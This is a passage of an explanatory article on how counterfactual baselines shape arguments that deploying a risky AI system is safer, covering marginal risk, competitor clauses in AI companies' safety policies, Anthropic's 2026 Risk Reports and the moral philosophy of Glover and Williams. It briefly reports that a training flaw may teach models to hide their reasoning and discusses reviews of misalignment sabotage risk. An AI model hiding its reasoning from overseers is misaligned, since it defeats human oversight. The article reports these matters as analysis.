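# Counterfactual baselines in arguments that deploying a risky system is the safer choice

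## The argument and the baselines it can use

Developers sometimes concede that a system is dangerous but argue that releasing it is safer than withholding it, because somebody less careful would otherwise supply a worse one. This argument depends on the baseline, which is the situation they compare deployment against. Often the baseline is a counterfactual, namely what would happen if the developer did not deploy. People can only estimate a counterfactual, since the release either happens or doesn't. The same release can look harmful compared with one baseline and protective compared with another. The argument has become prominent in frontier AI, where a handful of companies build models near the limit of current capability and watch one another closely.

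### Four premises

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the argument in its usual form in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The companies with the weakest protections would set the pace for everyone, and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives a version in which the rival is a government. He argues that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

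The argument needs four premises:

1. A rival will deploy a system of this kind.
2. The rival's system is comparable in capability and less safe.
3. The developer's release displaces the rival's instead of adding to it.
4. The developer has no safer option than release.

Anthropic states premises 1 and 2 more or less outright, as a scenario. It only hints at displacement, in the remark about who would dictate the speed. It introduces premise 4 through the alternatives it chooses to compare in that passage, which are pausing alone and continuing.

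The argument depends on each of its premises. If the rival never ships, its product poses no risk to prevent. If the rival's product is just as safe, displacing it does not reduce risk. If customers end up using both systems, the new one adds a second source of risk without removing the first. And if the developer could have waited three months and shipped something safer, showing that release is better than doing nothing does little to justify releasing now.

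### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk in a situation, for instance a 4% chance per year of some severe harm. Marginal risk is the difference between two such totals:

marginal risk = risk with deployment − risk in the baseline

A marginal risk figure is meaningless without a stated baseline, and even with one it doesn't show the total risk. A system that raises the yearly risk from 0% to 1% has the same marginal risk as one that raises it from 30% to 31%.

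Analysts favour the marginal figure largely because they can often estimate it when they cannot estimate the total. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that catastrophes are rare and depend on context, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. A comparison can still be informative when both probabilities are uncertain. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *MARIA* about AI systems that replace an existing process. To grade either the old process or the new one, an evaluator needs the right answers, which may arrive late, cost too much or never become known.

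Anthropic uses both terms in its own way. By absolute risk it means the risk that remains after its mitigations, which safety engineers usually call residual risk. By a marginal risk analysis it means an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" makes premise 1 part of the definition, so anyone who accepts the definition has already granted that the rivals' risk will exist whatever Anthropic does.

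### What a developer can compare with

At least eight situations can serve as the baseline. One is a world with no such system anywhere. Testers approximate it when they compare a novice who has a chatbot's help with a novice who has only textbooks and a search engine. A fixed-date baseline includes only the tools available at a named date. Anthropic uses one in a footnote on chemical and biological weapons, where it asks what a well-resourced team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives a world with only 2023-level technology as an example of a "pre-AI" baseline. The paper contrasts this with a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which one they use.

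Some baselines change as the technology advances. A developer can compare a new model with its own previous one or with a competitor's. Williams and colleagues cite an example of the first kind, the UK AI Security Institute's tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version. OpenAI made a comparison similar to the second kind before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack, then compared the resulting model with others. It was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. It seemed slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, without substantially advancing the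 frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with open-weight models has the advantage of requiring no forecast of what a rival might do, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. o3 is a closed model, so its existence does not give anyone access to its abilities without its owner's safeguards. Comparing a system with o3 instead gives a rough estimate of absolute risk, because the company had already rated o3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that, in general, a model which merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but observes that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against such baselines.

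With a moving baseline, many models can each add a small amount of risk without any single addition crossing a threshold, while the total grows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep" in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A baseline fixed at a particular date avoids this problem, but the Forum says it could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the threat landscape, some of which have nothing to do with AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists the absence of a shared baseline among the field's unsolved problems.

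Human performance is a natural baseline when a machine takes over a person's job. A bank can compare the mistakes of its loan-screening software with those of the clerks who did the screening before. This works as long as the software only replaces the clerks. If it handles ten times as many applications at the same error rate, it makes ten times as many errors, and comparing error rates won't show the increase.

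"Safer than not releasing" compares the release with the predicted world without it, which is the counterfactual in the strict sense. A company might forecast, for example, that if it holds back, a rival will ship in March and take most of the customers. Amodei (2026) makes this kind of claim about a whole company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that Anthropic, by operating in the right way, could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. Testers can rerun last year's model, but the world without Anthropic can only be forecast, often by a party with an interest in the answer.

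The best available alternative differs from the other baselines because the developer considers its own options as well as what others will do. It might compare a public launch with limiting access to two hundred vetted laboratories.

The last baseline is what a responsible actor ought to do, which is a standard of conduct rather than a prediction. The forum post *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, gives the example of a virus laboratory with poor security that runs a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, and then learns of a second laboratory that is just as careless. The author thinks it obvious that this does not make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. The relevant comparison is with a laboratory that has decent security. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because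 a competitor had caused more deaths.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of baseline affects the argument. Suppose the yearly risk of some severe harm depends on which of two systems is in use.

| Systems in use | Yearly risk of severe harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| The developer's alone | 2% |
| The rival's alone | 4% |
| Both | 5% |

The developer's release can correctly be said to raise or lower the risk, depending on the baseline and on how much it displaces the rival's release. It raises the risk from 1% to 2% compared with a world with neither system. In the predicted world where the rival deploys, the risk is already 4%. The developer's release lowers that to 2% if it fully displaces the rival's, but raises it to 5% if it displaces nothing, because both systems are then in use.

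A developer deciding in advance does not know whether displacement will happen. Let *d* be the chance that its release fully displaces the rival's, and assume that otherwise it displaces nothing. The expected risk with release is then

2*d* + 5(1 − *d*) = 5 − 3*d* (in per cent)

Abstaining gives 4%. Release does better only if 5 − 3*d* is less than 4, which means that *d* must exceed one third.

The one third comes from premise 2. In this example the developer's system adds 1 point wherever it appears and the rival's adds 3. If the rival's added only 2, the developer would need a chance of displacement above one half. If the two were equally risky, certain displacement would merely break even. (The example simply adds the two risks together, which the risks from several developers need not do.)

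So far the rival was certain to deploy. Suppose instead that, if the developer abstains, the rival deploys with probability *p*. Abstaining then gives an expected risk of 1 + 3*p* and release gives 2 + 3*p* − 3*pd*, so release is safer only if *p* times *d* exceeds one third. A developer that puts both the rival's deployment and its own power to displace it at 55% considers each premise more likely than not, but their product is only about 0.30, so abstaining is safer.

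The calculation also holds the rival's conduct fixed, and Amodei would object to that. His case for Anthropic depends less on displacement than on influence, a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy published safety techniques and match responsible practices to attract staff. In the example, such influence would lower the 5% figure for both systems together. If the figure fell below 4%, release would be safer than abstaining even with no displacement. But Amodei also grants that being ahead accelerates the field, which could raise the figure. His evidence for the good effect is mostly his own experience of recruiting, where he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. This is some evidence that rivals take an interest, but it shows little about how far the risk falls.

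### How much displacement to expect

Evidence on displacement among AI models comes mainly from market data, and it is mixed. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed daily usage from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps reach many models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly displaced Anthropic's own previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose usage fell after the release while usage of competing models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users quickly with no visible drop in usage of any of the models Fradkin had picked as likely competitors, which suggests that they expanded the market. Popular apps also used several models at once.

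On that evidence the chance of displacement looks small, perhaps below the one third that the example requires. But the data leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly, and lean heavily towards programming and role-play apps. Daily traffic on the platform also rose about fivefold over the period, so a competitor could have lost business to a new model and still shown no decline. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that although a growing share of firms use multiple models, most concentrate their use on one, which leaves more room for one model to displace another.

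Market share is an imperfect guide to risk. Accident risks, such as bad health advice, probably grow with the number of users, as Williams and colleagues argue, so a safer product can reduce them by drawing ordinary customers away from a worse one. Misuse is harder to displace, because a terrorist looking for help with a weapon has every reason to seek out the model with the weakest safeguards. A careful developer could win 95% of the market and that model would still be available. Some malicious users may not know which model it is, or may find it awkward to switch, so the careful developer's gains could still reduce misuse somewhat.

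### The option left out

Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook, because the phrase "safer than not releasing" covers only two options. Ziosi and colleagues write that a developer might weigh delay, restriction and additional mitigation alongside deployment. Amodei himself writes that the question is *how* to build AI as well as *whether* to.

Suppose the developer in the example can wait and release a version with better safeguards. The yearly risk would then be 1.3% if this version is the only system in use and 4.3% if the rival's is in use too. But the rival may establish itself first, so waiting lowers the chance of displacing it from 50% to 40%.

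| Option | Chance of displacement | Expected yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | none | 4% |
| Release now | 50% | 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 5% = 3.5% |
| Release later with better safeguards | 40% | 0.4 × 1.3% + 0.6 × 4.3% = 3.1% |

A developer that releases now can truthfully say that this is safer than not releasing, but it has passed over a safer course. Delay isn't always safer. Its expected risk is 4.3 − 3*d*, so it is riskier than immediate release once its chance of displacement drops below about 27%, and a developer in a very fast market might reasonably fear that. But the developer then has to support that claim with an estimate of the harm from delay, which a comparison with abstaining does not provide.

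The effect of waiting also depends on whether the rival waits too. If both held back for the same period and the developer kept its 50% chance, the expected risk of the later release would fall to 2.8%. Amodei proposes this sort of coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together, which they say do not yet exist. They write that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

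## What AI companies' safety policies say about competitors

The safety policies of several of the largest AI developers include clauses about what the developer may do if a competitor is less careful. Anthropic's clause is the oldest, and the company has changed its justification for it over time.

### How Anthropic's clause grew

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, defining levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It allowed one exception concerning other developers, which would not have covered an ordinary competitor cutting corners. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that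 global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if AI was useful in the defence. It would first consult governments, and it would make its case public as far as possible.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, set a much lower bar. Anthropic now said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the part from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not claim here that release is safer than holding back, and a developer could invoke a clause like this one even while raising the yearly risk from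 4% to 5%.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, argues that a pause by a careful developer could leave the world less safe. One column of a table in the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. Another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

The gap between the columns widens as the models become more capable. For AI that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard. For AI that could automate research and development, the industry standard is a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make even users backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan at that level is a list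 of activities, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development and systematic alignment tests. Anthropic doesn't guarantee how safe the result will be, but broadly expects to "lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk. This expectation uses competitors as the baseline, so a company could meet it even if every company's practices were inadequate.

Four revisions followed in under five months. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It appears to have still been in force in mid-November, when Zinner (2026) quoted its thresholds as current in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and found nothing newer on the company's policy page than an August risk report.

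### The dispute over the rewrite

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A commitment to pause may also be impractical, because nobody yet knows how to protect a model against the best-resourced states. A promise to pause until that is possible might mean pausing indefinitely, and a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to reinterpret the promise when the time came.

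An obvious problem is that, by Anthropic's own account, the situation it fears had not arisen. The 2024 clause already covered a reckless competitor, but someone had to identify one first, and the rewrite removed that requirement. The rewrite may also help create the problem it describes, because a company that gives up a unilateral commitment looks to everyone else like another competitor blazing ahead.

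How much Anthropic gave up by rewriting its policy depends on how binding the earlier version was, and some critics never thought it was very binding. A contributor to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that predates the rewrite, complained that Anthropic had presented the policy misleadingly. The contributor argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice until its safeguards were sufficient. If so, the rewrite mostly brought the text closer to what the company would have done anyway. That weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also gives readers less reason to trust the promises in the new policy.

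Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also plays down the importance of a strict promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls hoping that companies' voluntary practices would become a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and thinking that they might be the best protection available if it was weak. He argues that a widely practised safeguard can influence policy even when nobody has made an ironclad commitment to it. This is plausible for safeguards that companies already use, but less persuasive for a pause, because regulators could not copy one from existing practice unless some company had already paused.

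The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different problem in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The original idea was that companies would agree in advance to do Y if X happened. He argues that they should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case "should not count", because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. He no longer takes these safety policies literally. He expects a developer to find a way around a threshold that a harmless model has technically crossed, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed one.

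On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research-automation threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The timing is consistent with an innocent explanation, that the company was replacing a threshold it could no longer measure well, and with a less innocent one, that it was dropping a commitment shortly before it became burdensome.

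### What version 3.4 requires

The policy attaches extra duties to a marginal risk analysis when two conditions hold. Anthropic must have determined that the risk which systems like its own impose across the industry is high, and it must be relying partly on the comparison with other developers to justify going ahead. It then has to disclose four things:

- what it knows about how its current and future capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
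- how those comparisons affected its risk assessment
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
- what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation

Only the first of these four disclosures tests a premise of the argument, that the rival's system is comparable and less safe. Anthropic doesn't have to estimate how much its release would displace a rival's, or show that delay or restricted access would have been worse. It could make all four disclosures in full and still leave readers unable to tell whether release was safer than the alternatives.

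The approval procedure also changes, but only when the comparison of marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report and then share it with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the Board. In that case, the Board and the Trust must both give explicit approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer is also responsible for interpreting the policy, so one of the two people whose approval is normally enough may have to judge whether the role was "major".

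An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Commitment | Will Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
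| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

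The table has no row for a competitor that is close behind and careless, or whose safety practices are unknown. Yet this is when a developer is most likely to argue that release is the safer choice. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, which is weaker than a commitment. It is bound to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether a situation applies.

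Even the definition of "highly capable" contains a counterfactual. One way to cross the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline pace. In July Anthropic decided that doubling the pace relative to a world without AI tools is not enough. The pace must also be double the fastest sustained rate the company has observed without significant help from AI. Otherwise, AI tools could cross the threshold by offsetting a slowdown in progress from other sources, even if the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall pace could just as well stay steady. This is sensible, but it means that AI could greatly speed up research before either of the commitments to delay took effect.

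### Clauses at other companies

Section 4.3 of the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where a rival releases a system of "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in response, but it must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened, so uncertainty about a rival leaves its safeguards unchanged. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

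These conditions are stricter than anything in Anthropic's appendix, but they leave some room for a race to the bottom. If a careless developer weakens its protections, OpenAI can lower its own to a level slightly above that developer's. A third company with the same clause could then move to a level between the two. Both companies could truthfully claim to be more protective than the careless developer. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it depends heavily on the word "meaningfully". OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, so the conditions may change.

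Google DeepMind makes a more general reservation in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It says that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant developers apply them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This reasoning makes good sense for security against theft, since a thief who cannot steal one company's model can try to steal a comparable one elsewhere. It makes less sense for a filter that stops customers from misusing a product by accident or on impulse, because many of them would not look for another supplier. The framework gives no test like OpenAI's for deciding when other companies' failure to act justifies a change.

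The remaining companies consider competitors earlier, when deciding whether a model is dangerous at all. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta rates a model's risk as critical and stops development if the model would "uniquely enable" one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. Taken literally, "uniquely" means that either of two equally dangerous models could keep the other from being rated critical, because once one was available, the other would no longer be the only means of carrying out the attack. A developer with OpenAI's clause has to admit publicly that it is relaxing a safeguard it would otherwise need, but under Meta's test the same comparison can keep the critical rating from ever applying.

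Microsoft and Amazon use milder versions of this approach. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, takes into account how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from the same month, sets its threshold for weapons at material uplift beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. Both baselines change as the technology advances, so a capability that would have crossed the threshold in 2025 might not cross it after a rival has published it, even though the weapon is just as dangerous.

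### The Risk Reports of 2026

Anthropic has so far published two Risk Reports under the new policy, in February and August 2026, which give some idea of how it applies these rules. The meaning of their ratings depends on the term "absolute" risk, which Anthropic has used in more than one sense. In the policy, a threat's absolute risk is the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards. In the February report, it is the industry-wide risk that would exist if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

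The February definition describes a hypothetical world in which every developer is as careful as Anthropic. Risk could be rated low under this definition and still be high in the actual world, where some developers may be much less careful. The policy comes close to describing that actual risk when it makes the four disclosures depend on the risk from "AI systems such as ours" across the industry, but neither this nor the February definition gives the total risk that people face.

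Anthropic's February report rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low". This threat covers AI systems whose sabotage makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the changes. The post says the company also took a less favourable view of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon after discovering a gap in its filters. It lists the automated research rating as "low" in both reports, though Anthropic was less confident in it the second time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the February argument as one for "very low" risk, which does not quite match the post.

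METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered only that part of the February report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the risk of its automating any kind of research and development was very low. But the model had reached the top of most of the tests meant to measure this, so they provided little evidence. METR found that the determination therefore rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. They may well have been the people best placed to judge, but the views of 16 of the developer's own employees are weak evidence for a conclusion about catastrophic risk. A review of this one section also could not show that the company's broader decision to continue was sound.

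Anthropic made that broader decision in what it calls a risk-benefit determination. Its February report, which runs to more than ninety pages, has about four pages on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company and less than one on the overall risk assessment and the determination together. The August report has a similar section on benefits. Mowshowitz says its examples include the limited release of a model with strong hacking abilities, support for some safety legislation, and the publication of information about risks. Anthropic concludes that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test. "They would think that," Mowshowitz remarks. He grants the claimed benefits some merit but summarises the argument as "You should see the other guy." He also argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the best available company can still fall short of being good enough.

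Marginal risk probably did not formally determine either decision. Mowshowitz notes that the August report discusses marginal as well as absolute risk, but the special procedure applies only when Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high. With ratings of "low" and "very low", the company had little need for that procedure. The comparison with rivals seems to matter more in the section on benefits, where setting a good example and influencing policy count in favour of continuing. A developer can therefore rely on the argument that the world is better with it than without it, and never invoke the clause on marginal risk.

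The August report also contains evidence that the risk from rivals depends partly on Anthropic's conduct. In a section on what it calls acceleration dynamics, the company acknowledges that its work speeds up other developers in several ways. They train models on Claude's outputs without permission and use Claude in their own research. Anthropic's internal findings spread, and its success attracts investment to the field. Mowshowitz adds that competitors push harder when they are behind. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk treats the risk from other systems as unavoidable. But to the extent that a rival owes its capabilities to Claude, some of that risk was avoidable, and including it in the baseline credits Anthropic with being safer than a system it helped create.

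Whether Anthropic is the more careful developer also depends partly on what it does in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month failure. Mowshowitz says it involved roughly 50,000 people and attributes it to a label that marked their traffic as internal. He also reports that Anthropic's training process had accidentally exposed the private reasoning of several models to the system that rewards them, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. This affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These failures don't show that a rival does better. Anthropic chose to publish them, and a comparison based only on published failures would favour whichever company discloses least.

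For one threat, the August report gives numbers rather than just words such as "low". By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic puts the chance that a given hostile group tries to develop an unprecedented biological weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the range would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the figures he quotes. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially for accidental release. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and a company might prefer to argue about differences between developers because the total is so uncertain.

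### What outsiders can check

METR and Anthropic nearly disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold that its competitor commitments depend on. In August Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. As Zinner reports, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

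On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The first row of the appendix table covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the commitment to delay might soon apply, but only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close. Anthropic does not specify in the prospectus which future models it means or when it expects them, and says it is still evaluating the implications.

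Outside reviewers can see more than the public, within limits that Anthropic sets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on much wider access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but it means that competition, which Anthropic cites to justify continuing, also limits what outsiders can check about that justification.

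Staff may also depart from a policy. In its review of the first year, published in October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that this had minimal effect on safety. A company can find procedural slips like these by comparing its records with its rules, but the reasons behind a decision to release or withhold a model are much harder to establish. The August report describes Model 2, which Anthropic intended to keep for internal use and which was somewhat more capable than its best released model at the time. Mowshowitz could only guess at the reason for keeping it internal, suggesting that it might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too likely to help competitors catch up.

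## Moral arguments about acts that others would do anyway

A company that relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor assumes that someone else would cause the same harm anyway, and that this makes it acceptable for the company to cause it. The second assumption is a moral claim, and it does not follow from the first. Philosophers have debated it since the 1970s, mostly using examples about weapons research and murder.

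### Glover's weapons scientist

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research but says, correctly, that somebody else would otherwise do it. Glover points out that the same excuse would seem to clear hired killers and police torturers, since someone will always be willing to do those jobs. Few people would accept that conclusion. But the excuse is hard for consequentialists to answer, because they judge acts by their outcomes and the outcome seems the same either way.

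Glover separates the excuse that others would do it anyway from a weaker one, that a single act makes only a tiny difference. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. They later have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds a hundred beans and no villager would notice the loss of one, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch. This reasoning applies to harms that build up gradually, such as pollution, but not to elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing.

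Dividing up the harm gives the weapons scientist no reason to refuse the job, because the scientist's work replaces another person's instead of adding to it. Asking "what if everyone did that?" gives no reason either. Glover adopts the philosopher David Lyons's argument that a full description of the act has to include the equally qualified candidate waiting to take the job. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if they all refused.

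Glover thinks side effects provide a better answer. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, which the other candidates might not have done. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against that work without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and may start deceiving people outside work too. Small effects can also grow through what Glover calls spirals, as when a party that loses votes looks less likely to win and so loses more.

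These effects often defeat the excuse, but Glover doesn't think they always do. An obscure scientist with a large family and no prospect of other work may have little influence to lose and a lot to gain. If the consequences do favour taking the job, Glover says, we should accept that conclusion. He adds that it may sometimes be better not to publicise it, and he follows the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in placing this advice inconspicuously at the end of the essay. One worry he considers is that most people reason too crudely, and favour themselves too readily, to be trusted with such an argument.

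### Williams's George

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J.J.C. Smart, Williams describes a similar choice with higher stakes. George, a new chemistry PhD, has poor health and small children, and his wife's job, which supports them all, is straining the family. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will certainly go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal, so the research would go more slowly if George accepted.

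Utilitarians judge acts by how much they add to overall happiness, and Williams thinks they would find it obvious that George should accept the job. He traces this verdict to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George declined, he would therefore be responsible for the other chemist's extra progress.

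Williams objects that this ignores the other person's intentions. In his second example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams says the captain would be lying if he told Jim, after a refusal, that Jim had left him no alternative. Jim's refusal would give the soldiers an opportunity to kill the captives, but they would do it because they intended to.

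His deeper objection concerns integrity. George may have built his life around opposing chemical warfare, but a utilitarian has to treat that commitment as one satisfaction among many. George must then set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better consequences. That makes him "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available result. The more ruthless the people around him are, the more they determine what he ought to do.

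Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim, so he doesn't hold that people should always refuse to take part. He gives no rule for telling such cases apart, though he suggests it may matter that Jim's captives are real people in front of him, whereas the victims of George's research are hypothetical. It is therefore unclear how much worse the other chemist would have to be before George should accept. Williams also concedes that such examples arbitrarily restrict the alternatives, particularly in George's case, where a real person might find a third option.

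Glover is unconvinced by Williams. He calls the idea behind such refusals the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a brave person may have to let the lie come into the world, but not through him. When someone acts on this principle, other people usually suffer the consequences. Glover also doubts that moral feelings deserve so much trust, since an atheist who went to church as a child may still feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday. He suspects that people who side with Williams confuse admiring a man who cannot bring himself to shoot a captive with judging that he was right not to.

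Williams and Glover also disagree about side effects. Williams thinks George is too obscure to set a precedent, and that other people's motives in such matters are probably already fixed. He also argues that if taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, George's guilt about it is irrational by those standards and should count for nothing. Glover takes such feelings more seriously, because people who despise themselves find it harder to act morally. They could both be right about influence, but for different people. Glover observes that a refusal from someone like Bertrand Russell could have mattered enormously, while most people attract no such attention. The claim that one's choice makes no difference is therefore weakest for the people and organisations that others watch most closely.

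### When either act would have been enough

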